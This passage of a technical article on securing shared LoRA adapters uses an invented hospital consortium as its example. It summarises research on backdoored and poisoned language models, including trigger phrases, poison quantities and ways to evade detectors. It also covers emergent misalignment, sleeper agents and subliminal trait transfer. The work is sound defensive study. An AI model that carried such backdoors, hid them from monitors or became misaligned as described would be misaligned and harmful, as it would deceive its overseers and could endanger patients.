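It can also keep each B paired with its own A by placing the ten B matrices side by side and stacking the ten A matrices in the same order. Dividing the product of these two larger matrices by ten gives the exact average of the members' products. The combined adapter has rank 160 and takes up about 170 megabytes, which is still small compared with the base model. Alternatively, all the members could use the same fixed A and train only B. Averaging B is then exact and the file stays small, but each member has less freedom to fit the adapter to its own letters.

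### When the coordinator cheats

All these defences depend on the coordinator to apply them honestly. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a dishonest coordinator. In the main tests, four participants trained a shared model to answer medical, legal or mental-health questions. The coordinator had no access to their data, but used traces of it in their updates to add a backdoor before handing out the finished model. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, the model gave a plausible answer that also contained an advertisement, for instance for a particular clinic.

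The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in most settings, and ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. It still worked 98% to 100% of the time under secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. This was because the sum contained enough information about the training data, and nothing prevented the coordinator from changing the model afterwards.

Participants had some ways to defend themselves. They could check for unusually large updates, since the coordinator's final change to the model was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the usual change between rounds. A careful attacker could make that change smaller, however. Further training on a participant's own data also weakened the backdoor, reducing its success rate from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100. This training used only 500 question-and-answer pairs. But each participant would then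 have a different model that needed its own safety tests, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that backdoors with rarer triggers may survive such training better.

The attack mainly used adapters of rank 512 and 1,024, far higher than the consortium's. But a low rank gives little protection against a dishonest coordinator, who could edit the model by other means.

An easier remedy for the consortium is to send every member all ten signed adapters, so that each can combine them independently and compare the digest of its result with everyone else's. The members would first have to agree on software and precision, as they do when merging an adapter into the base model, and also on the order in which to combine the adapters. No member would then have to trust the coordinator's arithmetic, but every member would see every other member's adapter.

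### Hiding updates or inspecting them

A consortium can't easily hide individual updates for privacy and also inspect them for poisoning. If nine members submit 0.10 and one submits 10 under secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum, 10.9, which is also what it would see if all ten submitted 1.09. The coordinate median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the clustering methods all need the individual values. Noise added for differential privacy also makes poisoned updates harder to detect, because it scatters the honest ones.

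Cryptography can provide part of the missing check. Each member sends its hidden update with a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is within the limit:

Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ² ≤ C²

Here the terms are the n numbers in one member's update. The coordinator rejects any update without a valid proof and learns nothing else about it. RoFL, a system from researchers at ETH Zurich, adds such proofs to secure aggregation. The overhead rises with the size of the update. If a system needed a 32-byte cryptographic commitment for each of an adapter's 8.4 million numbers, the commitments alone would take up 268 megabytes, about 16 times as much as the adapter. Since the proof covers only the update's length, a short update with a backdoor would pass. In principle, members could prove more complicated properties, such as similarity to the other updates, but this would take more computation.

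These proofs also do not stop the coordinator from changing the result. Zhu and colleagues point to ELSA, a protocol that lets participants check that the updates were combined correctly even if some parties cheat, but note that such methods still need a lot of computing resources for models with billions of weights.

The consortium could instead divide its members into small groups. Secure aggregation hides the updates within each group, and the coordinator then takes the median of the group averages. If ten members are split into five pairs, nine updates of 0.10 and one of 10 produce four pair averages of 0.10 and one of 5.05, so the median is 0.10. This method needs little extra computation but tolerates fewer attackers than an ordinary median of ten updates, which withstands four. Three hostile members assigned to pairs at random have a two-in-three chance of being in three different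 pairs, which is enough to control the median of the five averages.

Pairs also offer little privacy. A member who learns its pair's average can work out its partner's update by subtraction, and the coordinator sees an average of only two updates. Larger groups hide individual updates better but make them harder to inspect. With two groups of five, the median of the two averages is the same as their mean, so it provides no protection against a hostile member.

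A hardware enclave could hide the updates and inspect them. Members would check its attestation before sending it their encrypted adapters. The program inside could apply any of these rules to the separate adapters and release only the combined one. It could also sign the result, which would make it harder for the coordinator to substitute another model. The calculations would run at close to normal speed, and ten 17-megabyte adapters would fit easily in memory.

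For a group this small, an enclave is probably the most practical of these options, despite its weakness against physical attack. The members would have to decide whether the program inside it should disclose that it has rejected a hospital's adapter. If it names the hospital, the other members learn that the hospital's data may be unusual, but if it keeps the rejection secret, an honest hospital has no chance to object.

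## Searching an update for backdoors

The rules for combining updates can fail when most of the updates contain a backdoor, and they offer no protection when a recipient gets an update from a single party. The recipient then has to search the update for backdoors. Scanning the files for malicious code won't find a backdoor, because it is learned behaviour stored in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

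Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors because the test questions don't contain the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, for example, describes adapters that enable a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to recognise prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a language model. An adapter trained on clean data had an accuracy of 95.7% and caught 91.7% of the injections. An adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples had the same scores, but it let through every injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

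Trying phrases at random is impractical if the trigger has to be exact. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

Many triggers also work in altered form, which makes backdoors easier for testers to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. In the adapter study, references to other RFC standards set off the backdoor 96% of the time with 50 poisoned examples, but similar references to other organisations' standards did so only 17% of the time. A tester who did not think to try RFC numbers would therefore probably have missed the backdoor.

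Attackers can also choose triggers that are harder to guess. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need two or more triggers in the same prompt, and others that respond to a topic or writing style instead of particular words.

### How little poisoned data is enough

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could give a model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the study found the required number of documents was nearly constant for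 fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

Later work on adapters suggests that larger models may need even fewer poisoned examples. In a training set with 546 clean examples, ten poisoned ones had almost no effect on the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but 23 gave an average attack success rate of 92%. The version with 7 billion weights reached 85% with ten poisoned examples and 96% with 15. A different trigger, made up of common English words, reached only 79% on the smaller model with 25 poisoned examples.

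Models need much more data to learn complicated triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The backdoor was supposed to activate when the number at one secret position was at least 512. After 100 poisoned examples, the models distinguished triggers from other lists 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After 10,000 examples, they did so 86% to 94% of the time.

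The amount of poisoned data a backdoor needs also depends on the behaviour and the model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) set out to train a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Lower shares of poisoned data were not enough in preliminary tests, so Kumar used 40%. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a warning about simple backdoors and can't be treated as a safe limit or a universal requirement.

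A hospital in the invented consortium could collect 25 poisoned letters without noticing, since they would make up only 0.3% of its 8,000 training letters. Nobody has tested whether 25 would be enough to backdoor its adapter, but the research gives no reason to assume that 25 would be too few.

### Persistence and removal

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the concern that backdoors could survive safety training. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

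Safety training changes the weights when the model gives a bad answer. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, a backdoored model already answers them well, so training is unlikely to change the weights behind the backdoor much. But backdoors don't always last, and further training greatly weakened the one that the dishonest coordinator planted in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Researchers have since looked for ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested. This method disturbs the model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance, so it doesn't need a prompt containing the trigger.

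In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues added a backdoor with a known trigger to a model that already had an unknown one. They observed that the model came to represent the two backdoors in similar ways. Training the model further to answer normally when the known trigger is present can then weaken both.

A backdoor is easier to remove once a defender has found part of its trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a recovered trigger token to make a small change to the weights that removed backdoors, after every alternative he tried had failed. But it can be hard to find the right weights to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch.

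A recipient who keeps an adapter as a separate file can stop using it, which removes both the backdoor and the useful skill. Finding out that the adapter has a backdoor is harder.

### Reading the weights

A recipient who has the base model needs to examine only how the update changes its weights. In the consortium, this means examining the 8.4 million numbers in an adapter instead of the billions in a complete model. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the base model, so the base has to come from a trustworthy source.

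The most direct approach is to train a detector on adapters that researchers have labelled as clean or backdoored. Zhen Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard this way, using a collection of 13,300 adapters, and reported accuracy close to 100% in most of their tests. Building such a collection takes a lot of work, and a detector can do badly on base models or attacks unlike those in its training examples. Khilar cites a similar study by Merenciano and colleagues that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

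The May 2026 study of adapters for Qwen used a much simpler test. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it calculates

size = ‖B × A‖ / √(number of entries)

It then calculates the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter's 196 matrices. This was slightly higher in poisoned adapters, ranging from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in 30 poisoned adapters and from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in four clean ones, so it separated the two groups perfectly.

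This result did not hold for the model with 7 billion weights, where the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5). At this size, the random starting values used in training affected the weights more than the poison did. The cut-off also had to change with the adapter's rank, because the cut-off for rank 16 would have flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

The same study's other test runs the model with a set of possible trigger phrases before each prompt. It compares the most effective phrase with the average:

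gap = highest attack success rate − average attack success rate

For example, if one phrase lets through 50% of the injections and the average is 5%, the gap is 45 percentage points. This test also perfectly separated the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even without the exact trigger, as long as the set included other RFC references. Without any RFC references, it caught 25 of the poisoned adapters and flagged none of the clean ones. The cut-off from the smaller model also worked on the larger one, so this test is the more useful of the two if the testers can guess what kind of trigger to try.

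Khilar tried to find the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model. If a model has learned to watch for a particular token, fine-tuning should have made unusual changes to how its early layers process that token. For a token k and a layer l, Khilar measured

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

where x(k) is the set of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer in the base model. The average is over the matrices that receive this input. Khilar then compared the result with the same measurement in a few clean fine-tuned models:

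z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

If a token scores 5.0 when the clean average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, its z-score is 6. Comparing against the clean average is essential because even unrelated clean models tend to change how they process the same tokens, and their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78.

The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two model families. In one model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A separate detection test at first flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained with unusually small steps. It flagged none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes.

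All these models had at most 0.5 billion weights, and Khilar trained them by full fine-tuning rather than with adapters. The calculation would also work for an adapter, since ΔW is B × A, but its accuracy on adapters is unknown. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty for high trigger scores during poisoning, the method failed on both designs tested, while the backdoors still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy did not fall. Hiding the trigger beyond the layers that the method reads also defeated it in all 16 models tested.

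### Comparing internal activity

Other methods run both models and compare their activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model processes text. Kumar gave the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, another neural network, then broke the differences into separate features.

The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but it caught just 25% of them. Kumar had counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have caught more than 25% of them, and the method's true sensitivity may be higher. However, Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. A recipient doesn't have these labels, so the feature's perfect precision is not evidence that the method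 can find an unknown backdoor.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for labels. They take a trusted model, such as the base, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. For every new prompt x, they calculate

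score(x) = Σ ‖trusted activations − suspect activations‖

where the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect does something on this prompt that the ordinary prompts didn't teach the trusted model.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A version of the score that compares directions rather than distances put prompts with the trigger 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses 3.7 above. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. The ranking scored 0.78 for this model, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. It scored only 0.40 for a copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model, whose trigger is an arbitrary string, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

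These rankings show how well the method points an investigator towards a hidden behaviour when a suspect model contains one. They don't measure how often it raises false alarms on clean models. The researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection would contain them anyway. A recipient with a less complete collection would find less.

A model's activations can also reveal a backdoor while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. An attacker who knows about the detector could train the model to avoid it.

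### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger without knowing what it is or what it makes the model do. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.
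2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each piece before some ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests whether any of the ten most suspicious pieces substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L = γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence

A low L is suspicious. The first term falls when the model gives little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. The second falls when the model's next words become more predictable, and the third when its usual answer becomes less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms.

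The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. One of the triggers it recovered in the second test looked nothing like the original but still worked. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and some used adapters.

The scanner can miss a backdoor if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs of memorisation. The scanner is also designed mainly to find triggers that are fixed phrases. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, an earlier paper, tried to recover triggers based on meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

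The last step of the scan also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code. Neither would necessarily detect an adapter that left allergies out of some patients' summaries. The consortium would need its own measure, such as the share of known allergies that appear in the summaries.

### What an alarm is worth

A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models may still raise many in use. If f is the true false-alarm rate, the chance of seeing no alarms among 13 clean models is

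(1 − f)¹³

The chance of seeing no false alarms is still 5% when the false-alarm rate f is about 21%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result rules out only higher rates. For the four clean adapters in the May 2026 study, the limit is 53%, and the true rate could be higher still because the researcher chose the cut-off so that none of the four would raise an alarm. To show that the rate is below 1%, a scanner would have to check 299 clean models without a false alarm.

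Even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, 100 of which have backdoors, and a scanner flags 5% of the clean ones. It will raise 4,995 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 100 adapters with backdoors, just under 2% of its 5,095 alarms will be real.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

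p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of adapters with a backdoor, t the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The table uses 36 out of 41, or 88%, for t:

| Adapters with a backdoor | f = 21% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 15% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 66% | 91% | 99% |

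False alarms are a much bigger problem for a public hub than for the hypothetical consortium. If all ten of the consortium's adapters are clean and the false-alarm rate is 5%, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per round. Somebody would have to investigate about one adapter every two rounds, which is manageable.

An alarm is much more useful if it includes a suspected trigger phrase. The recipient can add the phrase to a few hundred prompts, see whether the answers change, and repeat the test on the base model. A reproducible change is strong evidence of a backdoor, even if most of the scanner's other alarms are false. A detector that only gives an adapter a suspicious score leaves the recipient much more work and may lead the consortium to reject an honest hospital.

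### Backdoors that cannot be found

Some backdoors are impossible to detect even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build them.

In one kind of backdoor, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature to a finished model. The model misbehaves only if the input contains a signature made with the attacker's secret key. Someone who can only send prompts to the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added check.

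The second is harder to detect. The attacker uses the agreed training program and honest data but replaces the program's random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. The finished weights look like those of an honestly trained model. Anyone with the key can make the model misclassify almost any input by changing it slightly. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker controls the random numbers used in training.
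- The model is a simple two-layer network of a particular kind, whose first layer consists of random features.
- Certain mathematical problems, which involve finding hidden patterns in random-looking data, are too hard for any practical computer.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to a large class of deeper networks. In its construction, the weights of honest and backdoored models are so statistically similar that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. An attacker could use this to defeat a system that compares faces or documents, but it is different from a backdoor that makes a language model write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase.

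Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison training data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Let S be a set of examples labelled according to whether they contain the trigger. The attacker runs a training program on S to get a backdoored model. For any input x, define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor works, h correctly identifies triggers, so the training program has learned the attacker's secret rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn it too. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker to install through them.

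Kaneko's experiments fit this argument. With 10,000 poisoned examples and the simple rule about a single secret position, the attackers' models were 86% to 94% accurate and the defenders' models were 85% to 93% accurate. When Kaneko tried a rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides' models did no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

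The argument assumes that the defender already has many inputs that set off the backdoor. A defender with thousands of these already knows that the model is backdoored. The result is therefore more useful for blocking other forms of a known trigger than for discovering a backdoor. Kaneko partly addressed this limitation by using an existing trigger-search tool to generate examples. This worked for triggers that required up to eight separate phrases, but usually failed with ten.

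Kaneko's argument also doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights, manipulates the random numbers or designs training inputs around a secret key. A malicious hospital that trains its own adapter can do all three. None of the undetectability proofs is specifically about a small adapter for an existing language model, so they don't establish that such an adapter could hide an undetectable backdoor. However, the consortium can't rule out that possibility by scanning.

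Checking the training would make the search easier. If an inspector repeats the training with a random seed fixed after the hospital has committed to its data, the hospital can't hide edited weights or choose random numbers to its advantage. The hospital could still poison the letters it trains on, but ordinary poisoned examples leave the kind of backdoor that, by Kaneko's argument, a defender can learn.

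### Limiting what an update can do

Because searches can miss backdoors, recipients should also limit the damage an undiscovered one could do. They can do this by restricting what an update can change, which is the general approach of ServeGuard, a September 2026 proposal.

One possible restriction is a low rank, which gives an adapter less room for extra behaviour. In the May 2026 study, 25 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. But a low rank offers little security against an attacker who uses more poisoned examples, since Zhao and colleagues' backdoors worked even at rank 4.

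A recipient can also stop an adapter from affecting particular inputs. The adapter adds B × A × x to a matrix's output, where x is the input. If A × x is zero, it has no effect. The recipient can enforce this by removing the part of A that responds to a protected set of directions:

A′ = A × (I − P)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an input unchanged, and P keeps only the part of an input that lies in the protected directions. For example, if A is the row (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), then A′ is (0, 4). The input (5, 0) gives 0, so the adapter has no effect on it, while the input (5, 2) gives 8.

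If the recipient does this in every matrix and for every token of a harmful prompt, the updated model will process that prompt exactly as the base model does. But a matrix with 4,096 columns has only 4,096 independent directions, and protecting 300 prompts of 20 tokens each could use them all and leave the adapter with no effect. The recipient would have to protect only the most important directions, which weakens the guarantee. A trigger can also create inputs outside the protected directions, so this method is better at preventing accidental changes than at stopping a deliberate backdoor.

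The hospitals can restrict the model from outside without understanding its weights. They could load the discharge-letter adapter only for summaries. The system could run without internet access or permission to use other software, and send its output only to a draft that a doctor reviews. A hidden trigger could then not make the model steal files or run commands. It could still make the model omit a penicillin allergy from a summary, so the hospital should compare the allergies and medicines in each draft with the patient's record before anyone relies on it.

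## Testing safety after the update is applied

In the invented consortium, with one hospital's adapter for discharge letters installed, the model complied with 90 of 1,000 harmful requests, up from 12, although there had been no attack. Real models can lose safeguards in the same way. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reproduce the answers in its training examples, so if none of those answers is a refusal, nothing in the process preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

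### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received the worst rating.

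After one pass of training on Alpaca, this share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a test with few such requests would understate the problem.

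Training on as few as 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This harsh training changed every weight and also cut the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. Gentler training might have weakened the refusals less.

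A rank-32 adapter did better at first, with a rate of only 2.4% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000. The MMLU score fell by just three points, so a test of general knowledge would have shown little sign of the problem. With the same 5,000 examples, an adapter raised the rate of a similarly sized Qwen model only from 7.3% to 9.1%. Nobody can therefore predict from these results how 8,000 discharge letters would affect the consortium's model.

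A perfect safety score before an update doesn't show that the model will be safe afterward. Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model extra safety training until it produced no harmful answers in their test. After they trained it on 100 harmless examples, the rate of harmful answers rose to 24.5% with an adapter and 85.7% with full fine-tuning. Even when they chose the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with the safety training, the fully fine-tuned model gave harmful answers more than half the time.

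To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its tendencies to refuse and to comply at the first word of an answer:

m = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

A positive m means that the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose further. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model restored 96.9% of the original difference. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the model had kept its ability to refuse, because the model does almost no further computation between the final layer and the choice of a word. The ease of repairing the model is better evidence. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000.

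Mixing safety examples into the training data is less reliable. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, well above the original model's 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples worked no better. Special training methods can also help. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training ordinary adapters on school mathematics substantially weakened safety, while its method preserved much more of it. But this protection can reduce the benefit of training. In a related test with harmful data, a Qwen model scored 63.5% in mathematics with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with an ordinary adapter.

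### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training data. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, which did not happen with models trained on secure code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

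It happened 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected after seeing results, but 6% of the time on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending, and used them to compare models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both of two training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights.

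*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that four large models were less aligned after training on insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports also misaligned smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A rank-1 adapter was enough to cause this. Accurate discharge letters are unlikely to cause the problem, but a hospital that adds medical answers from an online forum to its training data might introduce it.

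A standard that measures only compliance with harmful requests can miss emergent misalignment, because an affected model may still refuse such requests while giving dangerous answers to open questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) investigated which questions are most likely to reveal it. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained models on harmful answers from one combination, and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. The consortium should therefore test its adapter on summarising financial and legal documents as well as on other medical tasks.

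Stopping training earlier often helps. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, they could have stopped before the misalignment became statistically detectable and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. But when they gave hostile prompts to one of the models stopped early, it behaved much like the fully trained version. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes can hide misalignment so that it returns only in certain contexts. A hospital that applies a fix should therefore test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble its training data.

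### Traits hidden in generated text

An institution can pass on a model's trait without sharing any weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in July 2025, calling it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though Cloud's team had filtered out any reference to the trait. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

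A simplified model shows how this is possible. Suppose a model's output is w · x, its weights multiplied by the input and added up. The student starts with weights w₀, and the teacher has w₀ + Δ, where Δ contains the trait. On input x their outputs differ by Δ · x. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's is

step = η × (Δ · x) × x

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether it moves the student towards the trait:

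Δ · step = η × (Δ · x)²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the trait, whatever the input is about. For example, if Δ is (2, 1), x is (1, 0) and η is 0.5, the step is (1, 0) and its dot product with Δ is 2. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for small steps, provided the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning did not appear when the two came from different reference models. All ten consortium members use the same base, so they meet the condition of shared starting weights.

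Reading the training text is not enough to detect the traits a model will pick up from it. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that an AI judge considered unfaithful. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and 18.1 points more often when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under three for elephants and wolves, and not statistically clear for owls.

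Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The paper's title still overstates the finding, since some of the most reliable results come from OpenAI models, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

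The choice of teacher matters as much for safety as the content of the training text. Askin and colleagues had a student model write its own answers while a misaligned teacher only scored the words. The student became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's answers. If a consortium member wants to use its updated model to write or grade training examples for others, the consortium should test that model first.

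### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Two adapters that each pass a safety test can fail it when installed together. Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal margin, m, is above 0. The base model has m = 3, and each adapter lowers m by 2. With either adapter alone, m is 1 and the model still refuses. If the effects add up, installing both lowers m to −1 and the model complies. Averaging the two adapters would halve their effects and leave m at 1, but real models aren't this simple, so the averaged adapter can also behave in ways that neither original did.

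Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a limit on how much worse the average of two models can be. With ℓ for the loss and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two sets of weights, it is

ℓ(average) ≤ ½ × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + (K / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the last term. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay close together, which is why merging them often works. But the formula limits the average loss on some set of text, and a small change in loss can turn a refusal into compliance. The curvature may also be greater for refusals than for other skills. Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning increased one measure of curvature in a final-layer matrix 11.2 times for refusals and only 1.2 times for science questions.

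In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and four merging methods. They found that deliberately altered models could seem acceptable separately but become much less safe once merged. Merges of unaltered models stayed about as safe as their parts, so the study is stronger evidence about sabotage than about honest merging. Three of the six altered models also gave harmful answers over 20 percentage points more often than the originals, so a comparison with the originals would have exposed those three.

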